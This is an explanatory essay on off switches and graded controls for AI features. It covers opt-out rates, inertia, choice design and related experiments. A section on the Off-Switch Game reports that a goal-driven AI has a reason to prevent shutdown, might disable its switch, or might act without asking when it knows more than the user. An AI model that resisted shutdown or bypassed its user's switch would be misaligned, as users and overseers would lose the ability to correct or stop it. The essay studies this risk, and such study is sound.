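Many people have relied on those tabs for years. A user might find the summaries useless and still leave the setting on, because an inbox full of advertisements would be worse. Google's records would then show AI features turned on, just as they would for someone who reads the summaries every morning. A low opt-out rate in Gmail would therefore reflect the value of the whole bundle and reveal very little about Gemini.

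Bundling can also affect whole institutions. In November 2026 Google told schools that they could turn off Gemini but would lose Google Search if they turned off the company's other AI features, according to Сизов's *DuckDuckGo пропонує свої послуги школам на тлі негативної реакції домінування штучного інтелекту* (2026). A school that kept those features might have done so only because it needed a search engine. DuckDuckGo promptly offered itself as a replacement.

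### Five explanations for a low rate

People may leave AI on because they are content with it, or at least indifferent to it. This is probably true of a large share of Firefox users. Most of the browser's AI features do nothing until someone uses them, so a person who ignores the sidebar has little to gain by removing it. The low use of the sidebar suggests that indifference is more common than enthusiasm.

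They may also not know the switch exists. The technology press covered Firefox's AI controls widely, but most of the browser's 200 million users don't follow news about browsers.

A third possibility is *inertia* among people who know about the switch. Varma says inertia makes it hard to win people over from rival browsers, where "there's just never a reason to question the default". He thinks people stay because those browsers are good enough, which shows how hard it can be to tell inertia from contentment. A useful test is to ask what the person would choose if both options took the same effort.

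The *loss of bundled functions* matters most in products like Gmail. It should explain much less of the low rate in Firefox.

The last explanation is *departure*. People who dislike AI enough to leave a product no longer appear in its figures. Departure is most likely where there is no complete off switch, as with Google Search. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results*, describes how Google's AI answers directed people who searched for phrases such as "no AI" to DuckDuckGo's No AI page. Firefox's years of falling market share are, on their own, poor evidence that AI drove people out, because the decline began long before Firefox had generative AI.

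Some simple arithmetic shows why the off rate can't settle the matter. Leave departures aside for a moment, and let w be the share of users who want AI off, k the share of those people who know about the switch, and a the share of those who know about it and actually use it. The off rate r is then

r = w × k × a

The same off rate can occur whether few or many users want AI off. Suppose that 2% of users want it off, two-thirds of them know about the switch, and three-quarters of those use it. The off rate is 1%. Now suppose that 20% want AI off, but only a quarter of them know about the switch and only a fifth of those get round to using it. The off rate is still 1%, but the provider is failing almost a fifth of its users, compared with 1% in the first case.

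Departures can hide even more dissatisfaction. A product might have 1,000 users, of whom 100 strongly dislike its AI. If 60 of them leave, 10 turn the AI off and 30 put up with it, the provider has 940 users and an off rate of about 1.1%, although 10% of its original users strongly disliked the AI.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The easiest improvement would be for providers to publish how many people opened the page with the switch. They could also report how many people who turned the AI off later turned it back on, which would suggest that they had missed it. To go further, a provider would need to run randomized experiments. The table pairs each explanation with a result that would support it.

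| Explanation | A result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Contentment | Most users choose to keep the AI when they must pick and both answers take one click |
| Ignorance of the switch | More people turn AI off after a notice tells them where the switch is |
| Inertia | The notice has little effect, but many more people turn AI off when the notice itself contains the switch |
| Loss of bundled functions | More people turn AI off when they can do so without losing anything else |
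| Departure | More people leave the product in a group that gets the AI features than in a group that doesn't |

A single product could show more than one of these results. For example, a notice might raise the off rate from 1% to 4%, and a button inside the notice might raise it to 9%. The provider would then know that some people had left the AI on because they didn't know about the switch, and others because using it took too much effort. If 85% still kept the AI when they had to choose between on and off, most users would seem content with it.

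The notice in such experiments can change people's minds as well as inform them. Some users may take an unexpected message about turning AI off as a warning that something is wrong with it. Others will click whatever closes the window. Researchers could check for this by first asking a random sample of users whether they know about the switch and whether they want the AI, then comparing the answers with what the same people do over the following months. The food company's pension survey used much the same method.

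Mozilla already records when people use the main switch or change a feature's menu, so for such a study it would only need to ask users what they want as well. It would be harder to study whether AI makes users leave, because Mozilla would have to withhold its AI features from some users for long enough to see who left, and then ask those who did whether AI influenced their decision.

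## What does an off switch protect, and what does it tell the provider?

An off switch lets someone stop an AI feature they don't want, whether or not anyone else uses the switch. This use is more important than counting dissatisfied people, and we can learn little about how users feel from a low off rate.

### Stopping a feature without explaining why

To use an off switch, a user only needs to know that they would rather do without the system. To adjust the system, they have to work out what is wrong with it and find a control that affects the problem, which can be hard. Someone who finds an email assistant irritating, for example, may not know whether they dislike the tone of its suggestions or how often they appear.

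Users can also easily check that an off switch worked by seeing whether the suggestions have gone. A user who asks for "less" of something has to watch the system for a while and remember how it behaved before. Checking an off switch is less reliable when it controls something users can't see, such as data collection.

An off switch also leaves the provider less to interpret. A company has to decide what "warmer" means before it can make a chatbot warmer, but the meaning of "off" is fairly clear, apart from arguments about which features count as AI. If the finer settings do nothing, the user can still turn the AI off, so for people who know about the switch, the product should never be much worse than the same product without AI.

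An off switch can protect even people who never use it, if the provider loses money when others turn the feature off. Suppose a provider earns $1 a year from each user who keeps an AI feature on, and 99 of 100 users do. Adding pop-ups would raise that to $1.02 per user. But if the pop-ups led three more users to turn the feature off, total revenue would fall from $99 to $97.92, so the provider has a reason not to add them. That decision would also spare the 96 users who would have kept the feature on despite the pop-ups.

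Inertia weakens this protection. If two of the three annoyed users never get round to using the switch, revenue rises to $99.96 and the pop-ups become profitable. A rarely used switch can therefore deter a provider from making a feature worse, but only if enough people would respond by using it and the provider would lose something when they did. A company that charges the same subscription with the AI on or off may lose nothing when users switch it off, and may even save on running costs.

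### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to a company or organisation that is getting worse. *Exit* means leaving it. *Voice* means trying to improve it by complaining or suggesting changes. A dissatisfied bank customer can move to another bank or write to the manager.

Exit can alert a company that something is wrong, but the company learns little about the cause because the people who leave usually have no interest in helping it improve. A complaint can explain the problem, but complaining often takes more effort than it is worth to any one person.

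An off switch gives users a partial exit, because they can stop using the AI and keep their browser or inbox. This is useful when the product has no good rival. It also puts less pressure on the provider than leaving the product would, because the provider keeps the customer. Graded controls are closer to voice because users indicate what should change, although they can only use a slider to make complaints that the provider expected.

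The possibility of exit can make voice more effective, since a company has more reason to listen to a customer who could leave. But exit can also remove the people whose complaints are most useful. Hirschman's example was parents who move their children from a struggling public school to a private one. The public school loses some of the people most likely to press for improvements, and may get worse for the children who stay.

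Something similar could happen with AI features. Suppose 80 users would rate a feature 4 out of 5, and another 20, who notice its mistakes, would rate it 1. The average is 3.4. If 15 of the 20 turn the feature off and stop rating it, the average rises to about 3.8, although the feature hasn't improved.

Loyalty can lead people to put off leaving (exit) and complain instead (voice). The Firefox testers who argued over the wording of a menu cared enough about the browser to try to improve it. The backlash that led Mozilla to add an off switch was another example of voice.

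### How much can a provider infer from silence?

Suppose a product has 10,000 users, of whom 7,000 are satisfied with its AI and 3,000 are dissatisfied. Over some period, 3% of the dissatisfied users use the off switch, as do 0.1% of the satisfied users, perhaps by accident or to save battery power. In total, 90 + 7 = 97 people use it, or about 1% of all users, the same share as in Firefox.

The other 9,903 users leave the switch alone, and 6,993 of them, or 70.6%, are satisfied. Among all 10,000 users, the figure is 70%. Knowing that someone hasn't flipped the switch therefore barely changes the provider's estimate of how likely they are to be satisfied.

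Not using the off switch is good evidence of satisfaction only if most dissatisfied users do use it. The table holds the number of dissatisfied users at 3,000 and varies how many of them use the switch.

| Share of dissatisfied users who flip the switch | Share of all users who flip it | Chance that a user who hasn't flipped it is satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 70.6% |
| 30% | 9.1% | 76.9% |
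| 60% | 18.1% | 85.4% |
| 95% | 28.6% | 97.9% |

The provider may not learn much more by waiting longer. If every user made a fresh decision each month with the same chances, a user who had left the switch alone for a year would have about a 77% chance of being satisfied. But someone who doesn't know the switch exists will leave it alone every month for the same reason, so a year without using it is no more informative than a month.

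Flipping the switch is much better evidence of whether a user is satisfied than leaving it alone. Of the 97 people who flipped it, 90 (93%) were dissatisfied. This is because dissatisfied users are 30 times as likely as satisfied ones to flip the switch, but only about 3% less likely to leave it alone.

The provider still doesn't know what the 90 people disliked. Some may have found mistakes, while others may have worried about privacy or objected to AI in principle. Better answers might win back the first group but not the others. The provider could ask people for a reason, but only after the feature is off. Asking earlier adds an obstacle, like the confirmation window that annoyed a Firefox tester.

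### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have studied a different question, whether an AI system would let a person turn it off. A system built to pursue a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether uncertainty about the goal could remove that reason.

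Their game has two players, a person and a machine. The machine is built to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth, on average,

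0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

A rational person who knows whether the action is good will allow it if it is and stop it if it isn't. Waiting for that person's decision is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does better by waiting because the person prevents the bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the machine is certain the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting.

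Now suppose the person allows every good action but stops only 5% of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.95 × (−10) = 2.2

That is barely better than acting at once. The same numbers apply to a provider deciding whether to add an off switch to a feature that helps 60% of users and bothers the other 40% just as much. Without a switch, the feature is worth an average of 2 per user. If everyone it bothers turns it off, the average rises to 6. If only 5% of them do, it rises to just 2.2, and 95% of the switch's potential benefit is lost to inertia.

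The comparison with a provider is limited because the machine in the game aims only to benefit the person, whereas a company may also want to hold people's attention or report high usage to investors. A company with these other aims may not want to offer a switch, even when users want to turn a feature off.

The game also leaves out other ways for the machine to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if such ways exist, the machine might have an incentive to disable its switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself whether to act.

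Overconfident machines are hard to correct, but designers can't solve that problem by making machines as uncertain as possible either. In simulations, a machine that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for its users. The loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### People who make mistakes or know less

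Deferring to a person makes sense only if the person's decisions are good enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

The earlier numbers show how good a person's judgement has to be. Suppose someone recognises good and bad actions equally well and is right a share x of the time. Waiting for their decision is worth

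0.6 × 10x − 0.4 × 10(1 − x) = 10x − 4

This is more than 2 only if x is above 0.6. The machine would already be right 60% of the time if it always acted, so it gains from waiting only if the person is right more often than that.

Accidental presses also matter, because when useful presses are rare, a few accidental ones can cancel the benefit. If the person who stops 5% of bad actions also stops 5% of good ones by mistake, waiting is worth 1.9, slightly less than acting at once.

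Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect person as someone who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. This model doesn't fit inertia very well, because a user who has never found the switch will leave a harmful feature on just as they would a slightly annoying one. Such users also make mistakes in only one direction, since they leave bad features on but don't turn good ones off.

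*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions about people's mistakes, as well as the earlier paper's assumption that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve. It works out what the machine should do for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the choice depends on just five statistics. The theory can therefore cover users who rarely act, but someone still has to measure how those users behave.

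A perfectly rational person can still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to people who can't see everything relevant to the decision. In the example above, someone who can't tell good actions from bad ones should allow them all, because they are worth 2 on average. Letting that person decide is therefore also worth 2, so the switch adds no value.

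Waiting is harder to justify when an AI agent knows something its user doesn't. Suppose the agent has read a message confirming that an unusual payment is correct, but the user hasn't seen the message and would sensibly stop the payment. If the agent can't show them the message, it would serve them better by paying without asking. But an agent that had misread the message would reach the same conclusion, so users have good reason to want the switch to work even when the agent is confident. They also need to see enough of what the agent knows to use the switch well.

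### Switching off, correcting and comparing

The off-switch game allows the person only two responses. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) considers what a machine could learn from a wider range of responses. It treats each response as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen written down. To interpret the response, the machine needs information about what else the person could have done and what behaviour each option would have led to.

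| What the person does | Options they chose from | What the machine can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the machine off | Off, or letting it continue | Stopping now is better than what it was about to do |
| Compares two behaviours | The two behaviours shown | The chosen behaviour is better than the other one |
| Corrects the machine | All the changes they could have made | This change is better than the other possible changes |

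One of their examples is a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If a person sees two routes to the same destination and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns to keep off the rug. It learns nothing about whether the destination was right, because both routes end there. If the person switches it off halfway, the robot can't tell whether the problem was the rug, the destination or something else.

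Jeon and colleagues assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that a person chooses option c is

P(c) = exp(θ r(c)) / Σ exp(θ r(c′))

where r(c) is the value to the person of the behaviour that c leads to, and the sum runs over all the options c′ they could have chosen. A higher θ means fewer mistakes. At θ = 0 the person chooses at random.

For an off switch, the formula implies that anyone who would be better off without a feature has a more than even chance of turning it off. Research on inertia gives little reason to expect that. A system that applied the formula to people who had never seen the switch would therefore wrongly count their inaction as approval. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a machine may infer people's preferences less accurately if it is wrong about which options they were choosing from. A designer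 could account for the effort of finding the switch, but would still need to know which users were aware of it.

A provider can learn more from an off switch when users have other controls. Suppose 100 users are dissatisfied with an email assistant. Forty want shorter emails, 40 want a less formal tone, and 20 want no assistant at all. If the only control is an off switch and all 100 use it, only 20% of the people who turned the assistant off wanted no assistant.

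Now suppose the provider adds buttons for length and tone. Of the 80 people who want one of those changes, 72 use the right button and keep the assistant, while eight turn it off anyway. All 20 who want no assistant also turn it off. Of the 28 people the provider sees turn it off, 71% wanted no assistant, so turning it off is now much better evidence of what a user wants.

Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types of feedback a *meta-choice*. They tested it in a simulation in which a robot had to reach a goal near lava, and a person could either correct its route or turn it off. A robot that took into account the person's choice to turn it off instead of correcting it could rule out more wrong ideas about what the person wanted than a robot that ignored that choice. The advantage disappeared when the person picked the type of feedback at random, and it grew as the person chose more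 carefully.

Real users may not choose so carefully. Someone in a hurry might turn off an assistant because that button is closest, even though they would have preferred shorter emails. The extra information is useful only if people can find the finer controls about as easily as the switch.

### An off button and a sliding scale

Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the Future*, asked people what control they would want over autonomous systems in their homes. They held two workshops of about 75 minutes each, with 32 people in total. Twenty were staff at the researchers' university, who volunteered in return for free pizza, and 12 were attending a Mozilla festival.

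The participants watched a slideshow about Donald, who lives in a smart home that controls the heating, orders his food, saves energy and monitors his lifestyle. In the first version, everything works well. In the second, the windows seem to open at random, the lights go out while Donald is using them, and the house sends his old car for recycling.

Many participants initially dismissed Donald's problems as technical faults that engineers would fix, but they became more concerned when they thought about their own homes. One man said, "The most important thing on a machine is the off button." He imagined a car that won't start because its owner has drunk a couple of beers, even though somebody is bleeding to death and needs to get to hospital.

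Another participant agreed that technology should have an off switch but pointed out that nobody would want a car to switch off at 70 miles an hour. A third worried that turning off all the car's smart features might let someone drive in an emergency but could also disable cruise control and the automatic gearbox. She wanted "a sliding scale of how smart do I want this car to be".

Nilsson and colleagues conclude that people expect to control autonomous systems by degrees and may need to turn them off completely only in critical situations. The participants' discussion supports graded control as a reasonable design idea, but it is weak evidence of how many people want it, because the participants were reacting to imaginary systems and many of them worked in technology or research. Nilsson and colleagues argue that the participants expressed common-sense expectations about home life that most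 people share. Even so, people who ask for a sliding scale in a workshop may never adjust one at home.

The objection about the moving car is sound however many people share it. The off-switch game assumes that switching off is always worth 0. Suppose instead that stopping abruptly is worth −20, while the action is still worth +10 or −10. A rational person would then let even the bad action continue, and waiting for their decision would be worth only 2, the same as acting at once. If the person could tell the car to slow down and pull over, and this were worth −2, they would do so whenever the action was bad, and waiting would be worth 5.2. Users may face a similar problem when they stop an AI agent partway through a task.

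## Does the way a choice is presented matter more than how fine it is?

Being able to tell a car to slow down and pull over helps only if the driver can find the control in time. Designers of software settings also have to decide how many options to offer and how to present them. In experiments, presentation has had a larger effect than the number of options on whether people change a setting at all. The number of options matters more once people have started adjusting, because it limits how closely the result can match what they want.

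Most of these experiments involve social media settings, cookie notices and phone privacy prompts. These choices are more like AI settings than pension choices are, because people make them in seconds and many don't care much about the outcome.

### Two options, shown in different ways

*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, funded by the communications regulator Ofcom, with 3,500 UK adults. Participants signed up to a mock social network, chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content", and then browsed 24 posts. Twelve of the posts contained hate, violence or misinformation under the first setting, and two did under the second.

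All participants had the same two options, but the sign-up page came in five versions. They could keep or change their choice after browsing. Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) adds a smaller test in which 700 more people saw a page with the reduced setting already selected.

| Sign-up page | Chose reduced content | Kept their first choice after browsing |
|---|---|---|
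| No default, examples of sensitive content behind a link | 24% | 87% |
| "All content types" preselected | 15% | 87% |
| No default, examples on the page | 29% | 88% |
| Tutorial that people had to complete | 27% | 91% |
| Tutorial that people could skip | 25% | 85% |
| "Reduced sensitive content" preselected (separate test) | 42% | 85% |

The share choosing reduced content therefore ranged from 15% to 42%, although the options never changed. The 42% comes from people recruited after the main trial, so that comparison is less reliable than the others. The effect of putting examples on the page is also uncertain, because it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Shakhina and colleagues didn't correct this part of the analysis for multiple comparisons.

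The examples don't seem to have taught people anything. When participants later sorted eight descriptions of posts into sensitive and not sensitive, every group got about six right. In the group that had to click a link to see the examples, only five people had done so. The researchers think that people already knew what sensitive content was, and that seeing examples made them think about it when they chose.

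People in the second group did not change their minds more often after seeing the feed. The researchers had expected them to, since the default had pushed some of them into a setting they didn't want. Across the main trial, about 12% of people who started with all content switched to reduced content, and about 13% of those who started with reduced content switched the other way. If those rates held in every group, the gap of nearly ten points between the first two groups would still be about seven points after the review.

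Effort can't explain this, because keeping a choice and changing it each took one click. Weak preferences probably explain a good deal of it. Participants were using a made-up network for a few minutes, and 48% of those who kept their choice said it was the right option for them. But 18% said they were worried about missing content they wanted to see, which suggests that a choice between two settings was too crude for some of them. Shakhina and colleagues suggest that people may prefer more tailored tools, such as hiding a single post, but they didn't test any.

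### A slider, a grid and a private mode

In *Active Online Choices* (2021), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, tested designs with different amounts of detail. It ran three randomised trials for the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, each with about 2,000 people. Participants read about three versions of a fictional person called Alex, one relaxed about privacy, one partly concerned and one very concerned. They picked the version most like themselves, then tried to adjust a mock settings page to suit that Alex.

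The comparison page in each trial was a simplified version of the settings on existing products. The new designs included:

- a *slider*, which let people choose a point along a range
- a *private mode*, which changed several settings at once but let people customise them
- a *four-box grid*, on which people chose their priorities for browsing
- a set of *graduated options*, each of which people had to turn on or off before they could continue.

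| Trial | Settings people got right on the ordinary page | Change with the new designs |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | About 65% | Slider, up 21 points; private mode, up about 14 |
| Web browser | About 36% | Four-box grid and graduated options, both up about 35 points |
| Social media | Just over 70% | No significant change with a slider, a private mode or toggles |

The smartphone trial comes closest here to directly comparing coarse and fine controls. Both new designs helped, but the slider helped more than the private mode. The difference was clearest for people who had picked the very concerned Alex and so had the most settings to change. They did well with the slider, but no better with the private mode than with the ordinary page. This Alex found notifications distracting, but pressing "Private" didn't reduce them, and most of these participants never opened the custom screen where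 they could have done so.

Another smartphone design had a similar weakness. It let participants hand the decision to an outside organisation, which could be a technology company, a mental health charity or a consumer organisation. Many picked the technology company. Its settings suited the relaxed Alex, so people acting for the very concerned Alex had a lot to correct by hand, and they did worse than people with the ordinary page.

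We can't credit all of the improvement to sliders and grids, because the ordinary pages had preselected options and the new smartphone and browser designs had none. Some people may have scored higher because they couldn't leave a wrong default in place. This could explain a large part of the 35-point gain in the browser trial, where people using the graduated options had to choose one for every setting.

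In the social media trial, the new designs helped some people and confused others. More participants scored above the 50% they would have got by leaving the settings on the ordinary page unchanged, but more also scored below it. The Behavioural Insights Team suspects that letting people change several settings with one click also made it easier to get several wrong. Some participants complained of jargon. Yet people felt more in control with all three new designs, so a provider that measured only how its users felt would have considered the redesign a success.

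These trials tested whether people *can* get the settings they want once they are on the right page and have been told to change something. Most users of an AI product get no such instructions, so the slider's 21-point advantage helps them only if something leads them to the slider.

### Detail on a cookie notice

Cookie notices, which ask for permission to collect data through a web browser, are an example of a choice people face while doing something else. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that displayed eight designs of these notices, four times each, during their ordinary browsing.

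Some designs had "accept all" and "reject all" buttons on the first page. Others left out the reject button, so people had to go to another page to refuse. Leaving it out raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points.

In a second experiment, both buttons stayed on the first page, and some designs added options beneath them to allow or refuse particular uses of people's data, particular companies, or both. Listing the uses lowered acceptance by about 9 points, listing the companies lowered it by 20, and listing both lowered it by 12.

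People hardly used the fine control, although it seemed to matter almost as much as the reject button. Across the two experiments, they selected particular uses or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. In another 103, they submitted the detailed form with everything still off, which amounts to refusing. The lists probably worked mostly by showing people how many companies wanted their data and giving them another way to say no.

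Detail that people had to look for had even less influence. About 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page, and people ignored the scrollable lists more than two-thirds of the times they saw one. The participants were a small group, mostly young and university-educated, and many were recruited through a computer science mailing list, so other users would probably explore less. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, none of the seven participants opened the "Customize" page of a cookie notice before the researcher opened it for them.

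A much larger experiment on a German shopping site supports the same conclusion. Nouwens and colleagues report that Utz and colleagues found acceptance of 0.16% when the detailed options started unticked and 83.55% when they started ticked. The options were equally detailed in both cases, so the default accounted for almost all of the difference.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, tested which parts of the presentation matter. They recruited people in the United States to install a browser extension that replaced the cookie notices on thousands of websites for a week. In ordinary browsing, people accepted all cookies on 61% of the notices with a neutral design. Hiding the reject option behind an extra click reduced refusals by 9.4% in ordinary browsing and by 17.8% on websites the researchers asked people to visit. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance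 by at most 3.8%, and greying out the other buttons raised it by less than 2%.

An extra click therefore affected users' choices much more than colour or order did. This suggests that, in an AI product, putting the off switch one screen away matters more than making the button blue or grey.

The same experiment found that people can seem to have finer preferences than they do. When participants saw only the neutral design, 31% made different choices on different websites, compared with 69% when the designs varied. Many in the second case were just responding to the design of the notice, so a company could wrongly conclude from the 69% figure that most people want to decide site by site.

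### When Apple asked everyone

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps unless the user turned on "Limit Ad Tracking" in the phone's settings, which few people did. Since then, Apple has required each app to ask before tracking, and almost everyone has seen the question. An app can't use Apple's advertising identifier to track anyone who hasn't agreed.

*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) estimated the effect from records of about 30 billion advertising slots a day. In the United States, the share of iPhone use that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. On Android, where the rules stayed the same, it remained at about 94%. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) gives similar figures after the change, with 17% of users trackable on Apple devices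 and 91% on Android.

Kraft and colleagues also break down the American figures for one day before the change and one day almost a year after it. On the first day, 21% of adults had opted out using the old switch. By the second, 46% had blocked tracking requests from every app. Apps put the question to 93% of the others, and 64% of those people refused. The share of adults who had refused in one way or the other was therefore

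0.46 + 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.64 ≈ 0.78

or 78%. These percentages give more weight to people who see more adverts, and one of the three researchers runs an advertising technology company. Still, the change is far too large for either of these things to explain it.

If we had judged opposition to tracking by use of the old switch, we would have put it at only about a fifth of adults. The off rate for AI in Firefox could understate opposition to AI for the same reason. But it might not rise as steeply if Mozilla asked everyone, because AI features give users something they can see, such as a translated page, while the benefits of tracking go mostly to advertisers and app makers.

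Apple began asking people directly, reversed the default and let them decide app by app, all at the same time. That last change gave people finer control, but nearly half of adults used the coarser option and blocked every app at once. Kraft and colleagues suggest that people who care about privacy may prefer to refuse once, or that repeated requests may have annoyed people into blocking every app.

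The wording of Apple's prompt made a difference too. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain one of two prompts and asked what they would choose. The first, which Apple requires other companies to use, asks permission to "track" the user. The second, modelled on the prompt for Apple's own adverts, describes the benefits of personalisation. Of those shown the first prompt, 13% said they would agree, compared with 25% for the second.

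The word "track" seems to have misled some people. The first prompt led to a 9 percentage point increase in the share who thought agreeing would give the app their location. One participant in *I'm trying not to get hacked* similarly connected the word with Find My iPhone, Apple's service for locating a lost phone.

Two of the five researchers in the wording experiment worked for Meta, which said Apple's change would cost it $10 billion in a year. But even their results suggest that wording was a minor cause of the refusals, since three-quarters of people turned down the friendlier prompt.

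Some industry figures make tracking look more popular. *Marketers embrace privacy, with 50% of users opting into tracking* (Knowles, 2025) reports data from AppsFlyer, which sells advertising measurement. People who have blocked all requests never see a prompt, so the share of people who agree when an app asks will always be higher than the share of all users who allow tracking.

### Can there be too many options?

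*Choice overload* is the idea that extra options can make people choose badly, put off choosing or feel less happy with what they chose. If it is common, providers have a good reason to offer a simple switch instead of a page of sliders.

Kraft and colleagues cite an estimate that the simplest cookie decisions take up 22 seconds of an average person's day, while more detailed decisions would take over 15 minutes and customising every possible detail would take more than an hour. Nobody is likely to spend an hour a day on cookies, so most of that fine control goes unused.

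In a study by Farronato and colleagues, participants spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral notice and visited 53 different websites a week. If every site had a notice, people would spend about six and a half minutes a week on them, worth roughly $4 at the average American wage. The researchers then used a model of people's choices to compare different rules. Replacing today's typical American notices with the best possible design would be worth $0.60 a week to each user. Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what happens when they close a notice would add another $0.20. Replacing all the notices with one choice in the browser would be worth a further $3.70.

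In this model, the coarser control is much better, even for people whose preferences vary from site to site, because the better fit isn't worth the extra time it takes to decide for each site. This result depends on how much people value a few seconds, and it assumes that a wrong cookie setting does them little harm. A wrong permission for an AI agent could do someone much more harm than the loss of 7 seconds.

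Other results count against choice overload. The cookie notices with the most options didn't stop people from answering. The effect of detail also didn't grow steadily with the number of options, since showing both lists seemed to change acceptance less than showing the companies alone. In the smartphone trial, people did better with a slider than with a single private mode. Among people who know about content controls but don't use them, 14% told Ofcom the controls were too complex, while 66% said they didn't need any.

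None of these experiments increased the number of options step by step while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from them how many are too many. They suggest that people often ignore extra options instead of being overwhelmed by them. Ignored options do little harm on a second page, but they do more when a user has to get through them to reach the off switch.

### Presets, timed prompts and reviews

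A settings page can offer both simple and detailed control by opening with a few *presets*, which are ready-made combinations of settings, and keeping the individual settings underneath. An AI writing assistant could offer "off", "only when I ask" and "suggest as I type", with separate controls for tone and length below. Firefox's AI controls page is a simple version of this.

The private mode in *Active Online Choices* was a preset with detailed settings beneath it. It helped people on average in the smartphone trial but not in the social media one. "Private" left notifications on, which shows how presets can go wrong. People assume that a preset covers everything its name suggests, and few check. Someone who picks "only when I ask" would reasonably expect pop-ups to stop as well as suggestions.

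Presets still depend on the user opening the page. Another approach is to ask people about a setting just after something has annoyed them. Ofcom tested this in a second trial, with 3,602 UK adults on the same mock network. Everyone started with all content types. One group saw no prompt, and the others saw a pop-up about their content settings, either near the start or after they disliked a sensitive post (or after the last sensitive post, if they disliked none).

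| | No prompt | Prompt near the start | Prompt after a disliked post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked their settings | 4% | 18% | 21% |
| Ended with reduced content | 2% | 7% | 13% |

Any prompt made people much more likely to check. The timing of the prompt had only a small effect on whether they checked, but a larger effect on what they did next. About two in five of those who checked after an early prompt ended with reduced content, compared with about three in five of those who checked after a prompt that followed a disliked post. People who have just seen something they dislike have a clearer idea of what they want to change.

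The message also mattered. Pop-ups that said the change took just two steps led 23% of people to check, compared with 17% for pop-ups about being in control of the feed. This fits the earlier model of procrastination, because the two-step message may have corrected people's guess about how long the task would take, even though the task itself was no shorter.

Even with the best-timed prompts, 87% of people still ended up with all content types. When Ofcom asked participants about their usual preferences, only 39% said they were comfortable seeing everything, and 49% preferred reduced content. Some of the mismatch comes from the experiment, since 41% of those who didn't check said they were curious about what was on the network. The prompts are also easy to miss or forget, and fewer than half of the people who saw one remembered it afterwards.

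Each person saw only one prompt, so the trial can't show how soon people would tire of them. Farronato and colleagues varied the minimum gap between cookie notices, setting it at either ten minutes or an hour, and found no significant effect on what people chose. But an AI product that asked about its settings every ten minutes would be a nuisance, whatever people answered. Providers that ask often also risk blanket refusals like those on iPhones.

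A third possibility is a *periodic review*, in which the product shows people their settings every few months and asks whether they still suit them. The sign-up trial included one review, but it came minutes after the original choice, when people had little new experience. Someone who has used an AI assistant for three months knows much more about what it gets wrong, but none of these experiments tested a review after that long.

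A review could also show people what a different setting would have done. The graduated options in the browser trial encouraged people to try their settings for a week, but the trial ended before anyone could. An email assistant might instead show a user three of last month's messages, rewritten in a shorter style, and ask which versions they prefer. The user could then judge the setting by its results rather than guess what "less detailed" means.

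## Do graded controls on recommendation feeds change what people see?

A *recommendation feed* is a stream of videos or posts that software picks for each person, such as TikTok's "For You" page or the YouTube homepage. These feeds probably have the best-tested graded controls of any AI product, because researchers can create accounts, press the buttons and count what appears next.

Some of the controls can change a feed a great deal for someone who uses them persistently. But most people rarely use them, and many don't know they exist, so the controls usually have much less effect.

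Recommendation feeds use two kinds of signal. *Implicit signals* come from what people do anyway, such as watching a video to the end or skipping it after a second. People send *explicit signals* on purpose, such as by liking a video or marking it "Not interested". TikTok relies heavily on implicit signals. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's advice that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

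But people also watch things they don't want. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, analysed a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and found that people watched about as much of the videos they flagged as unwanted as of the ones they didn't flag. Software that used only watching time couldn't identify the unwanted videos.

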